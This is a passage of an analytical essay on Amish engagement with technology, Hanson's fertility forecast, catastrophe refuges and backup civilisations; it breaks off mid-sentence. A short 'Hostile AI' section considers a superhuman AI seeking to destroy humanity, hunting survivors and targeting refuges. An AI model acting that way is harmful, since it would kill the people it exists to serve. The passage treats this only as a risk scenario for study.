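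Some Amish businesses have started using artificial intelligence. For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the reporter Erik German visited the Wengerds, an extended family in Holmes County, Ohio. Daniel Wengerd is a minister whose church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. He used a chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine's note. *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that his relatives and their neighbours use chatbots mostly for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication firm employs about 30 people, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

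Few Amish do this. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* cites a local historian's estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried AI, which would be at most about 2,000 people in a settlement of around 40,000. The people German met use AI almost entirely at work, and one of them said he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he had no device to do it on. But Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, researched an excavating machine by calling a chatbot's telephone number from his flip phone. Banning certain devices does not keep out a service that people can reach through a device the church permits.

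The Amish once used only horse-drawn ploughs, but now also use diesel engines, compressed air, solar panels and, in a few workshops, chatbots. They have kept some control over what they adopt and how fast, but their move into business has weakened it because a firm that refuses too much technology may lose its customers.

### What the Amish take from the country around them

Amish districts govern much of their members' daily lives, but they have no army, police force or criminal courts. The United States and Canada protect them from invasion and robbery. Amish patients go to hospitals whose staff trained at universities, and Amish firms buy engines and steel from outsiders and also sell to them. When an Amish sawmill in Geauga County, Ohio, caught fire, Amish America's *Amish Business* reported that twenty fire companies from four counties came to help the local one. The Amish pay income,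 property and sales taxes towards such services, but they could not produce many of these goods and services themselves.

The Amish also need the state to excuse them from some of its laws. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military conscription, from the requirement to attend school until age sixteen, and from Social Security, the national system of pensions and insurance. During past drafts, Amish men who objected to fighting could usually do civilian work instead.

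The school exemption comes from the US Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Three fathers, two Amish and one from a related church, refused to send their children after eighth grade, when the children were fourteen or fifteen, and a local court fined them five dollars each. They argued that high school would draw their children away from the church just as they were learning to work and live as Amish adults. The Supreme Court ruled that forcing the children to attend would violate the families' freedom of religion. It gave weight to the Amish record of nearly three centuries as a self-supporting and law-abiding community. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the Court had not asked what most of the children wanted.

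The Social Security dispute began when Congress brought self-employed farmers into the system in 1955. The Amish believe that a church should look after its own old and sick members, and many refused to pay. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, Valentine Byler, while he was ploughing. Congress exempted self-employed Amish in 1965, on condition that they gave up the benefits. To qualify, a religious group must have existed since the end of 1950 and must provide for its dependent members, so a community founded today on the same principles could not get the exemption.

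Congress wrote this exemption for self-employed people, and it suited the Amish less well as they moved into business. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish carpenter with employees had to pay the tax on their wages. Congress extended the exemption in 1988 to cover Amish workers with Amish employers. The Amish depended on Congress, where they had no members, for both the original exemption and its extension.

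A pacifist group without such a host would be in the position of the Moriori, who refused to fight the people who invaded the Chatham Islands. In September 1757, during a war between Britain and France, Native American warriors allied with the French attacked the farm of Jacob Hochstetler, an Amish settler on the Pennsylvania frontier. According to family tradition, his sons reached for their hunting guns and he forbade them to shoot. The attackers killed his wife and two of their children and took him and two sons captive.

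The Mennonites of southern Ukraine, who shared the Amish belief in non-resistance, lost the state that had protected them. Russia had invited them to settle there in the late eighteenth century and excused them from military service. When the state collapsed in the civil war after the 1917 revolution, armed bands robbed their prosperous villages and killed hundreds of people. Some Mennonites formed armed units, against their teaching, and about 20,000 later emigrated to Canada. In Schmookler's terms, these responses were imitation and withdrawal. The Amish would probably face the same choice if American protection ended, and they would have few places left to go.

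A host can endanger an enclave as well as protect it. Swiss authorities imprisoned, expelled and sometimes executed Anabaptists for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. No Amish congregation survives in Europe, where the last one merged with its Mennonite neighbours in 1937. By then the persecution was long over, and the remaining Amish had gradually emigrated or joined other churches. The Amish way of life has lasted where a state both defended its members and tolerated their differences. (Some writers imagine powerful AI systems protecting future enclaves in the same way.)

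### Hanson's forecast

In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that one or more insular, fertile cultures, possibly the Amish, will take over the world by having more children. His other main example is the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, who live mostly in Israel and the United States. Haredi women in Israel have more than six children on average.

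Hanson's argument begins with falling birth rates. A population needs a little over two children per woman to replace itself, and most countries are now below that level. He expects the rest to follow as they grow richer, and world population to peak and then shrink. A smaller economy supports fewer specialists and researchers, and an older population is less inventive. He therefore expects innovation to fall at least as fast as the economy. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he describes "a several century economic decline and innovation pause" that starts in about 40 years.

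Refusing new technology puts a society at a disadvantage when its neighbours improve theirs every year, but much less so if their progress has stopped. Hanson expects insular groups to keep growing through the decline until they make up most of the population. He compares them to the early Christians, who by his account had more children than other people in the Roman Empire. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, he says modern societies have promoted innovation partly because they feared falling behind their rivals. If all of them slow down, that fear fades and they can refuse new technology, as Robert Wright thought they could once conquest ended.

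Hanson considers insularity harder to achieve than high fertility. Countries with very different cultures have all moved towards smaller families, which suggests to him that ordinary national differences give too little protection from a shared world culture. He also explains Amish rules on technology by the need for insularity. A car or a telephone brings members into contact with outsiders, and so does sending someone away to learn medicine or machine repair. An engine that stays on the farm leads to less of this contact.

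The arithmetic is simple. If a population of 400,000 doubles every 20 years, its size after t years is

N = 400,000 × 2^(t/20)

An Amish population of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years would reach 12.8 million in a century. Reaching 8 billion, roughly the present world population, would take 14.3 doublings, or about 290 years. With the 22-year doubling time of the past decade, it would take about 315 years.

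### Whether the growth can last

Small changes in family size or retention make a large difference to this result. The table below assumes that a generation lasts 28 years and that every child who stays in the church marries another member. Growth per generation is then the number of children per couple, multiplied by the share who stay and divided by two.

| Children per couple | Share who stay | Doubling time | Time from 400,000 to 8 billion |
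|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 21 years | 300 years |
| 5 | 85% | 26 years | 370 years |
| 4 | 85% | 37 years | 520 years |
| 5 | 70% | 35 years | 500 years |
| 3 | 85% | 80 years | 1,100 years |
| 3 | 70% | 400 years | 5,700 years |

Real families are more complicated, but the growth the Young Center reports falls between the first two rows. With three children per couple, the Amish would still have larger families than most Americans, but their population would grow too slowly to matter on Hanson's timescale.

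Such a fall is plausible. Amish families were considerably larger a century ago, and the Amish groups that farm least tend to have fewer children and retain a smaller share of them. The evidence is too limited to show that leaving farming is the cause, but nearly all the large settlements are moving away from farming. However, retention has improved over the same period.

Forecasts for other religious groups have failed in this way. The sociologist Rodney Stark projected that Mormons, growing by 30 percent a decade, would number 63 million by 2080. The church's reported membership grew by about 18 percent between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 million to 16.7 million, and birth rates in largely Mormon Utah have dropped below replacement. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself doubted that groups that lose many of their young people could keep growing for long.

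Hanson answers that some groups will fail and others will not. He thinks the Mormons came too close to the surrounding culture and took on its habits. If one branch of the Amish accepts smartphones and small families while another refuses both, the stricter branch will make up more of the next generation. This is a reasonable reply, and Amish churches do split often. But it makes the forecast hard to test, because any group that fails can be described as not insular enough. Hanson also accepts that lasting groups of this kind have appeared only a few times in the past few centuries, so there may be few branches for this selection to act on.

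### Land, cities and a whole economy

Commenters on Overcoming Bias objected that 300 million Amish could not all live in small farming communities in the United States. A rough calculation supports them. If each household of seven had 60 acres, 300 million people would need about 2.6 billion acres, more than the country's entire land area. The 12.8 million Amish expected after a century would need about 110 million acres, roughly an eighth of present American farmland. So the supply of land would not limit Amish growth for several generations, though land prices have already pushed many Amish into other work.

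If the Amish moved to cities, they would mix with other people and might adopt their smaller family size. One reply in the same discussion was that the problem is mixing rather than city life, and that a larger Amish population could build its own towns. Bnei Brak, a mostly Haredi city near Tel Aviv with around 200,000 people and very large families, shows that this is possible. But the Haredim have centuries of experience of urban life, while the Amish have organised their lives around small districts where everyone knows everyone else.

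Internet use among the Haredim rose from 28 percent in 2008 to 49 percent in 2018, while their birth rate hardly changed. If a group can stay insular and fertile while using modern technology, the people who inherit the future Hanson forecasts may not live in low-technology societies.

The hardest change for the Amish may be running a whole economy. Amish children can leave school after eighth grade because other people's children become surgeons, chemists and engineers. If the Amish were half the population, they would have to train many of these specialists themselves. Hanson thinks doctors who study outside are already among the members most likely to leave. The Amish could do without some products, but a shortage of antibiotics or diesel engines would raise death rates and cut harvests. Hanson grants that expanding to fill an economy would be difficult, and replies only that he sees no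 competitor in a better position.

### Political reaction and defence

Hanson himself warns that the Amish may also lose the tolerance they enjoy as they become more numerous. He points out that Americans let Amish parents raise their children in ways that might bring a visit from social services to anyone else. Other voters may come to insist on longer schooling or different standards of childcare, which could bring Amish families closer to the national norm. Hanson opposes such pressure because he thinks groups like the Amish may be all that prevents humanity from eventually dying out.

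In Israel, the growth of an exempt minority has already led to a dispute over its exemption. In 1948 the government excused about 400 Haredi religious students from military service. The Haredim are now more than an eighth of the population, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had no legal basis for continuing to exempt them as a group. Haredi parties have fought the change in parliament and on the streets. As the Haredim have grown in number, they have gained more votes to defend their exemption, but other Israelis also have a stronger reason to end it.

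Defence would also become a problem if the host state weakened. One commenter on Hanson's blog predicted that a small, technologically advanced group would always beat a large, backward one, as Cortés beat the Aztecs, though Cortés had a great deal of Indigenous help. Hanson thinks the Amish are pacifists mainly because army service would mix their young men with outsiders. He says they would no longer need pacifism once they could fill whole units of their own. This treats a religious belief as a means of staying separate, but the Anabaptists held to non-resistance even when it meant death, and the Hochstetler family did so when there was nobody around to mix with. Some Ukrainian Mennonites did take up arms when their protection failed, but the decision divided the community.

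### Population growth and the speed of technology

The forecast assumes that technology will not disrupt the trend for 290 years, which is a long time. In 1736, 290 years before 2026, there were no steam-powered factories, vaccines or railways. Hanson's answer is that innovation will pause, so the forecast depends heavily on whether it does.

Jim Rutt, who interviewed Hanson, doubted that a smaller population would end progress. He argued that if population fell from 10 billion to 2 billion, discoveries would come more slowly but still accumulate, and people might start having larger families again. Hanson replied that nothing in the present decline would make it stop at 2 billion, and that ancient Greece's population shrank without births recovering. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that competition drives innovation more than population does. Competition must matter, but rivals with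 fewer researchers and smaller markets would probably still discover less.

Hanson makes an exception for human-level AI and for an end to ageing, either of which could keep the economy growing without more births, but he thinks both are unlikely to arrive before the pause. Many AI researchers would put the probability of human-level AI within 40 years much higher than he does. If they are right, the decline in human researchers may not slow innovation at all. The Amish might still be numerous, but the surrounding society's technology would be advancing further beyond theirs, and their numbers would do little to reduce their dependence on that society.

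## Isolated peoples and built refuges as a backup for humanity

If American society collapsed, the Amish would lose their hospitals, their supply of engines and the police who protect them. The Sentinelese would lose very little, because they feed themselves from one island and its reefs. Some researchers who study global catastrophes have therefore suggested that isolated peoples might outlive the high-technology societies around them and keep humanity going. Others want to build refuges where a group could survive a catastrophe and then help with recovery.

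### Three designs for a refuge

Hanson (2007) argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that a large disaster may kill most of its victims indirectly. Electricity, water, food and transport depend on one another, so a long failure of one can cause the others to fail. In his example, the collapse that follows the disaster kills 49 of every 50 people who survived the disaster itself.

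Whether a refuge is worth building then depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. Let T be the world's population and S the strength of a disaster, measured by the number of people it would kill if there were no limit to how many could die. If everyone is equally vulnerable, a disaster kills everybody once S reaches T, and it is very unlikely to leave just a few hundred survivors. If people differ a great deal, Hanson suggests that the number killed, D, follows

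1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with S equal to T then kills half the population, and one 99 times as strong kills 99 percent. The last few people are extremely hard to kill, so there is a real chance that the number of survivors falls close to the minimum needed to continue the species. In that case, a refuge could prevent extinction. Hanson puts the minimum at 100 people living near one another, because groups of about 70 seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. He estimates a one in 500,000 chance per year of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people. That estimate extrapolates from past war deaths far beyond any war on record, so it only illustrates the model.

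Hanson imagines a refuge of secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine, with a way to watch the surface and block the entrance. He would house real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers there with their tools, since 100 people could not run an industrial society and might not even manage a farming one. They could take turns in the refuge and otherwise live simply in a protected region to keep up their skills.

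Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, borrowed an idea from engineering. Engineers cannot foresee every way a ship might sink, so they fit lifeboats, which help whatever the cause. His equivalent for humanity is an underground shelter far from any city, with about 150 people aged 18 to 40 living in it at all times. The state would draft them at random, like jurors, and replace them every year or so. Each new group would first spend several weeks in quarantine. The shelter must always be occupied because a microbe might spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, and people who fled to an empty shelter would carry it in with them.

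The residents could seal the shelter from inside. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms and fish tanks for decades, and the stores would include scientific records, practical manuals and equipment for restarting industry. Jebari compares the shelter's cost to a large nuclear submarine's, about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a shelter would cost far less than the $700 billion he roughly estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people.

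Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, listed ten desirable qualities:

- isolation from the catastrophe and its aftermath
- secrecy
- self-sufficiency
- a continuous population
- accessibility to people who are not already inside
- desirability, so that people want to live there
- pleasantness
- a way to monitor the outside world
- enough founders to repopulate the world
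- resources for rebuilding, such as seeds, tools and libraries

Some of these conflict, since a secret refuge is hard for latecomers to reach. Their ideal is a refuge completely cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. This protects the residents from both the catastrophe and desperate survivors. But stored food takes up a lot of room, and growing plants may require a connection to the surface, so they suggest making food chemically. An underground refuge would also overheat unless pipes carried the heat into rock, groundwater or ice.

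### Beckstead's three-part bet

Beckstead (2014), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more doubtful. He argues that a refuge has special value only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. He sets aside how likely each catastrophe is and asks which ones could meet the last two conditions.

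| Type of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology, some physics disasters | Nothing, because the people inside would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, because enough people survive elsewhere |
| Lasting damage to the environment | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, because the damage remains when people come out |
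| Intense but temporary destruction | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Possibly the only survivors, though this is unlikely |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | A protected food supply |
| Social collapse | A very severe war or pandemic | An organised group with supplies and skills |

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. Nobody appears to have built one, and Beckstead doubts that it could spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone.

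In a food crisis, the world would still have grain stores, livestock, fisheries and wild animals. A refuge would hold only a tiny share of this food, but outsiders could not take it. If there were enough for some people but not for all, fighting or equal sharing could leave everyone else short while a hidden group kept eating. However, armed people who seized a grain elevator might also keep themselves fed. After a social collapse, Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive, which would be over 800,000 people today. Many would know how to farm or hunt, so a refuge would add little to the survivors' skills. It might still help by keeping people, food and tools in one place with some organisation.

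Beckstead also points out that some refuges already exist, although most were not designed to preserve the species. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with food for about four and a half months. A US nuclear submarine carries over 100 people and can stay submerged for more than 90 days. He also cites an estimate of more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, well below Survival International's present count. They meet few carriers of disease and can live without modern technology. He thinks it would be very hard for any catastrophe that refuges could help with to kill all of them at once.

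This makes the third part of the bet harder to win. If isolated peoples would survive anyway, a new bunker would not save humanity from extinction, so its builders have to show that it would help in some other way.

### An engineered pandemic

Suppose somebody releases a virus that spreads through the air, causes no symptoms for weeks and kills nearly everyone it infects. This meets the first condition. People in Jebari's shelter would probably survive if they sealed it in time. The yearly change of residents is the weak point, because a virus whose incubation period is longer than the quarantine could enter with the new group.

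Isolated peoples would escape unless something carried the virus to them. Beckstead thinks infecting all of them would take a special effort, such as spraying the virus from aircraft or designing it to spread through animals. However, some Amazonian groups live within a few miles of loggers, and they could be in more danger after the pandemic, because patrols would stop and survivors might flee to remote land. Even refugees who didn't carry the engineered virus could do great harm by bringing measles or influenza.

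Measles might disappear if the remaining people lived in small, scattered groups, but influenza is harder to escape. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, warn that migrating birds can carry it even to remote islands. (Alexey Turchin is not the Peter Turchin who studies the growth of states.)

The third condition depends on whether the aim is to keep humans alive or to restore an industrial society. If one isolated people with enough members survives, the species continues without a bunker. But Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that advanced technology depended on particular European habits of science and industry and might never have appeared without them. If Mokyr is right, people trained in science might rebuild industry when foragers would not. Beckstead considers this the most plausible way a refuge could improve the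 chances of recovery from such a disaster, though he adds that even trained people might fail.

### Hostile AI

Beckstead considers an attempt to destroy humanity by an AI system far more capable than any human too destructive for refuges to help, because the AI would have little trouble finding and killing the survivors. A bunker full of engineers might even be an early target, since its construction would leave records and its residents could become a threat.

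Turchin and Green think small, remote groups might do better, because hunting them down could take an AI more effort than it was worth while they posed no immediate danger. Turchin and Green accept that the AI's calculation might change over time. Like the Mapuche, these groups would be safe only while the stronger side saw too little to gain by coming after them. An AI might also kill people without looking for them, for example by taking over land or changing the atmosphere for its own purposes.

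Even if a few islanders survived, they would fail the third condition because the AI would still be there. They could go on fishing, but descendants who built cities and power stations would attract the AI's attention, which the islanders had escaped.

Turchin and Green also describe a less extreme case, in which a faulty command or a computer virus makes an army of drones attack people indiscriminately. People on an island without drones could wait until the machines ran out of fuel and ammunition, after which the rest of the world would be open to them again. Isolation is therefore much more useful against a malfunction that ends by itself than against an enemy that can plan.

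### Surviving and rebuilding

For the first few years after a catastrophe, the skills of foragers and small farmers matter most. Isolated peoples use these skills every day, while a randomly drafted office worker might have only a few months' practice at growing vegetables. Hanson warns that machines in a refuge would soon break down and that books would teach little of practical use to such a small society. But foragers' knowledge is local. A Sentinelese fisher knows the reefs of one tropical island, and much of that knowledge would be useless on a cold grassland.

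Isolated peoples may also cope badly with a long loss of sunlight. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption* explains that a nuclear war, eruption or asteroid strike could put soot, sulphur dioxide or dust into the stratosphere and affect the climate worldwide. Peoples who depend on forest gardens have no stored grain to live on if several harvests fail. Beckstead notes that humans with simple technology survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, so such a disaster need not kill everyone. It could still kill many small groups, especially since most isolated peoples live in one region, the Amazon.

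Records and specialists become more useful as the population grows. Survivors who can read how to make a vaccine or smelt iron do not have to rediscover the method, but they need enough people to spare some from producing food. Jebari also worries that earlier generations have used up the easily reached coal and oil, so he would store solar panels and manufacturing equipment. Hanson expects the lost resources to make little difference, because past growth does not seem to have depended much on natural resources. Jebari's concern is more convincing for the early stages of industry, when people would have only simple mining tools.

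Hanson uses 100 as the number of people needed, while Turchin and Green give 100 to 1,000. The founders of Polynesia and America are weak evidence for the lower figure. A 2011 mailing-list post, *homo sapiens as endangered species*, points out that the first Americans may have been the first group to succeed, after others had died out without leaving a trace. The post discusses refuges for more than 2,000 people. In the Brazilian simulations, groups of more than 500 nearly always lasted a century, but recovery would take much longer.

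Growing from 100 people to 8 billion takes about 26 doublings. By Hanson's figures, early farming populations doubled about every thousand years, so recovery at that rate would take about 26,000 years, though his own estimate is less than 20,000. Hunter-gatherers doubled only about every 250,000 years, so survivors who never took up farming would need 6.5 million years. Yet Amazonian peoples recovering from contact have often doubled in 18 years, and at that rate 26 doublings would take less than 500 years.

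UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* describes research on why human population growth was close to zero for most of history, even though twentieth-century forager populations grew. The researchers think periodic catastrophes wiped out the gains. A few hundred survivors could therefore multiply quickly for several generations and still die out in a drought or an epidemic.

A few hundred people might also lose difficult crafts, as the Inughuit lost the skill of making kayaks after an epidemic. Migrants taught it to them again, but the last people on Earth could not count on such help. A group that small could probably keep humanity alive for some time, but only much later generations could run an industrial society, whether the founders were foragers or engineers.

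### Islands and recent research on refuges

Turchin and Green looked for islands that could support 100 to 1,000 people for a long time. A suitable island would be several thousand kilometres from large settlements and have fertile land, a harbour, no airport and a mountain high enough for people to escape a tsunami. They estimated that the world has about a million islands but found only a few suitable.

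One of the refuges Turchin and Green favour is Kerguelen, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 kilometres from Réunion and has about 45 residents at a scientific station, along with 3,000 sheep. But it has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build ships and leave. Turchin and Green also consider New Zealand, which they think could maintain roughly mid-twentieth-century technology by itself. If it did, they expect its people could repopulate the Earth within several centuries.

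Turchin and Green call Chatham Island a proven refuge because people have lived there for so long, though its remoteness did not save the Moriori from invasion. Turchin and Green accept that an island might need defences after a catastrophe, when thousands of ships would be at sea, some carrying armed or infected people.

In reply to Beckstead, they argue that even a one percent better chance of survival is worth considering. They also think the most extreme catastrophes are much rarer than slightly weaker ones. If so, many disasters that would kill everyone outside a refuge would be barely strong enough to do so, and people inside might live. This is a fair answer to the claim that refuges are useless, but isolated peoples narrow the range of disasters in which only a new refuge would save the species. Beckstead would rather spend the money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on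 ways to produce food quickly after a disaster.

A refuge may not have to be small and remote. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) reports a study by the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who argue that China and Western Australia both served as refuges during the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. Both kept trading, and China has more than a billion people and long land borders. But Covid-19 killed only a small share of the people it infected, so drivers, sailors and border guards kept working. They might not in a pandemic that killed most people who caught it.

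*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn et al., 2026) reviews 152 documents on which places could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, the loss of electricity and similar disasters. Islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during Covid-19, compared with 194 elsewhere. Australia, New Zealand and Japan were the only countries with evidence of resilience to all three types of disaster reviewed: loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure and biological disasters. All three countries depend on trade, and Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place on Earth is a complete refuge.

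The review also helps explain when low technology is an advantage. Regions that use little fertiliser or machinery should keep producing food if electricity and supply chains fail, but they produce less in normal times. Isolation makes it easier to keep out disease but harder to get help. Effective government and low inequality improve resilience to all the disasters in the review, which suggests that most countries could improve their resilience more through better government than by building bunkers.

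According to a 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, so estimates of how much a refuge would reduce the risk are highly uncertain.

### People who never agreed to be a backup

Outsiders cannot ask isolated peoples whether they are willing to serve as a backup for humanity. Asking would require contact, which could kill them and would end the isolation that makes them useful as a backup. The Conversation's *North Sentinel Island* argues that nobody should infer what uncontacted peoples want from how they treat trespassers.

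Noticing that the Sentinelese might survive a pandemic does not wrong them, but an ethical problem arises if outsiders act on that fact. While a group wants to stay isolated, protecting its land serves both its own wishes and other people's wish for a backup. If the group later asks for vaccines, steel tools and a school, however, outsiders who value it as insurance have a reason to refuse, because regular contact would expose it to the same disasters as everyone else. If they refused, the group's children would go without medicine for the sake of reducing a risk that their people did nothing to create.

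Turchin and Green nearly raise this problem when they discuss the peoples of the far north, who might survive an ice age but are losing their old skills as they come to depend on rifles and motor boats. They suggest that preserving those skills may be an important defence against extreme cooling. Paying elders to teach young people who want to learn would harm nobody, but discouraging a hunter from buying a motor boat, for the sake of people thousands of miles away, would be hard to justify.

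Hanson's plan at least involves people who could be asked whether they want to take part. But between turns in the refuge they would live simply in a protected region, and the region's managers would have a reason to stop them from changing how they live. Jebari would draft people for about a year, with some pay and medical exemptions, whereas an isolated people kept apart as a backup would serve for life without knowing it.

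Isolated peoples' value as a backup for humanity is also a poor basis for their rights. Their claim to their land and their lives does not depend on whether they are useful to anyone else. If governments came to believe that submarines or bunkers would be better backups, this reason for protecting the forest would disappear.

Researchers also disagree about what a backup is supposed to preserve. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the whole field to one group's values. A footnote in Jebari's paper, for example, defines "humanity" as the thinking beings who belong to "our global civilization". Read literally, this excludes the Sentinelese, so humanity would be extinct if only they survived. On that definition, they could be a backup only if their descendants built another global civilisation, and nobody knows whether they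 would want to.

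## Separate civilisations as a safeguard, on Earth and on Mars

Jebari's shelter and Hanson's mine would keep a few people alive until a disaster had passed. A more ambitious idea is to divide humanity into several complete societies, so separate that no single disaster strikes them all. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, a post on the EA Forum, calls this modularity. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Modularity keeps disasters local but does not make them rarer, and it relies on survivors elsewhere to resettle the places that disasters empty.

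### Butterflies and empty meadows

The post's main example is the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly that flies poorly and lives in small groups in separate meadows. A storm or a disease of its food plants can wipe out a whole group. Every group dies out sooner or later, but the species persists because the wind sometimes carries a butterfly to an empty meadow, where it starts a new group. Ecologists call such a set of groups a metapopulation. On the Åland Islands in the Baltic, the butterfly could live in about 4,000 meadows but usually occupies only a few hundred, and these change from year to year.

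The ecologist Richard Levins published the standard model of this process in 1969. Let p be the share of suitable sites that have a living group. If all the other sites were empty, each group would found new ones at a rate c. Only a share 1 − p of the sites is empty, so new groups actually appear at the rate cp(1 − p). Existing groups die out at a rate e, which removes ep. The share of sites with a living group therefore changes at the rate

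dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

When nearly all sites are empty, 1 − p is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to (c − e)p. A few surviving groups will then multiply if c is greater than e, and dwindle if it is not. To find where the growth stops, set dp/dt to zero and divide by p. This gives c(1 − p) = e, or

p* = 1 − e/c

Suppose the sites hold human societies, each with a death rate e of 0.1 per century, so that a society lasts ten centuries on average. If each society founds new ones at a rate c of 0.4 per century, three-quarters of the sites will be inhabited in the long run. At 0.2 the share is a half, at 0.11 it is 9 percent, and at 0.1 or below all the societies eventually die out. The condition c > e means that a society surrounded by empty sites must found more than one successor, on average, before it collapses.

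Sandberg applies a similar model to civilisations in *Grand Futures*, a book manuscript that the post describes. In the model, civilisations die at some rate, and the living ones start new civilisations and resettle dead areas. With fairly reasonable values for these rates, the yearly risk of losing every civilisation becomes low enough for humanity to last as long as the stars shine, although each civilisation remains vulnerable. The model assumes that the civilisations' risks are fully independent.

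It also helps if the death rate stays constant over time. Sandberg told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that civilisations do not seem to become more likely to collapse as they age. He concludes that they probably collapse through bad luck, and that the best protection is "backup civilisations" that can resettle the space a failed one leaves.

Levins's equation works well for thousands of meadows but less well for three or four planets, because a run of bad luck could empty them all at once and leave nobody to resettle them. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how many copies of something are needed for it to survive indefinitely. If each of N independent copies has a probability µ of disappearing in a given period, the chance of losing them all is µ^N. If N stays fixed, that chance recurs every period, so total loss is bound to happen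 eventually. The number of copies must therefore keep growing, but growth in proportion to the logarithm of time can be enough. For example, if each copy has a 10 percent risk of disappearing per century, one sufficient schedule would have three copies after 100 centuries and nine after a million centuries.

### How shared dangers limit the benefit

Suppose three societies each have an independent 10 percent chance of destruction in the next century. The chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that a common cause destroys all three together, the chance of losing all three rises to 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001), or about 2.1 percent. Adding a fourth society would reduce this only to 2.01 percent, while halving the common-cause risk would reduce it to 1.1 percent.

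Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared causes of collapse to be the main risk in practice. They also consider cases in which only some societies share a fate. If three of five societies always survive or collapse together, then by their formula the five are no safer than three independent ones. Two cities that get their grain through the same ports should therefore count as one when the danger is a collapse of shipping.

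The common-cause risk may also grow with the number of societies, since each one might start a disaster that reaches the others. The last column of the table below replaces the 2 percent risk with a 0.1 percent chance per century that any given society destroys them all.

| Number of societies | Independent risks only | With a 2% common-cause risk | With a 0.1% chance that each destroys all |
|---|---|---|---|
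| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.41% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.0% | 9.5% |

With these invented figures, three is the safest number of societies, and a hundred are nearly as dangerous as one. A low-technology society would be an exception, because it could outlive the others but could not destroy them. But it would be poor at resettlement, since its people might be unable to reach another continent, let alone another planet.

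Societies can share a danger even if they never meet. If Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds for each of them, every society that continues its research will eventually make the same dangerous inventions. They would probably do so at different times, so if one society were ruined, the others could take warning, but only if the news reached them.

### Why resettlement needs contact

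The butterflies need meadows far enough apart that one storm does not hit them all, yet close enough for an occasional crossing. Complete isolation would protect each group from its neighbours' misfortunes, but no butterflies could ever resettle an empty meadow. The post gives an extreme example from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. In roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried some regions permanently out of one another's reach, so neither disasters nor settlers could cross between them.

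Contact also makes it easier to recover lost skills, as the Inughuit did with kayak-making. But contact that brings teachers and settlers can also bring measles, or invaders like those who conquered the Moriori.

The risk of a danger spreading between Earth and Mars depends on how long it takes to cross, as well as how often people make the trip. With present rockets, the journey to Mars takes six months or more, and the planets are well placed for it only about every 26 months. Most infections would become apparent on the way, so the trip would serve as a quarantine, except against a virus designed to stay hidden for longer. A radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes, so harmful software or instructions for making a weapon could reach Mars before anyone on Earth noticed a problem.

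Resettlement must also be fast enough. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), Sandberg notes that a population still recovering from one disaster is more vulnerable to the next, so even a smaller disaster might wipe it out. Ecologists have generally found that bad conditions are more dangerous when they come in long runs, because they can outlast the recovery. For example, if a nuclear winter lasted a decade, settlers who arrived in its second year might also starve.

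*Security Among The Stars* assesses space settlement as a protection against extinction and treats the spread of local catastrophes between settlements as a central problem. It also identifies a conflict between safety and cost. Making everything locally is safer but much more expensive, while trade helps a new settlement support itself financially but exposes it to its suppliers' disasters if it imports essentials such as medicines and spare parts.

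### The safe city test

According to the author of the modularity post, most discussions begin with a favourite project, such as a base on Mars, and then list the dangers it might help with. The author prefers to begin with one danger and ask how to separate people from it. The post offers a thought experiment for this, which is to design a "safe city", as cheaply as possible, for one kind of catastrophe. The city must pass a test that runs both ways:

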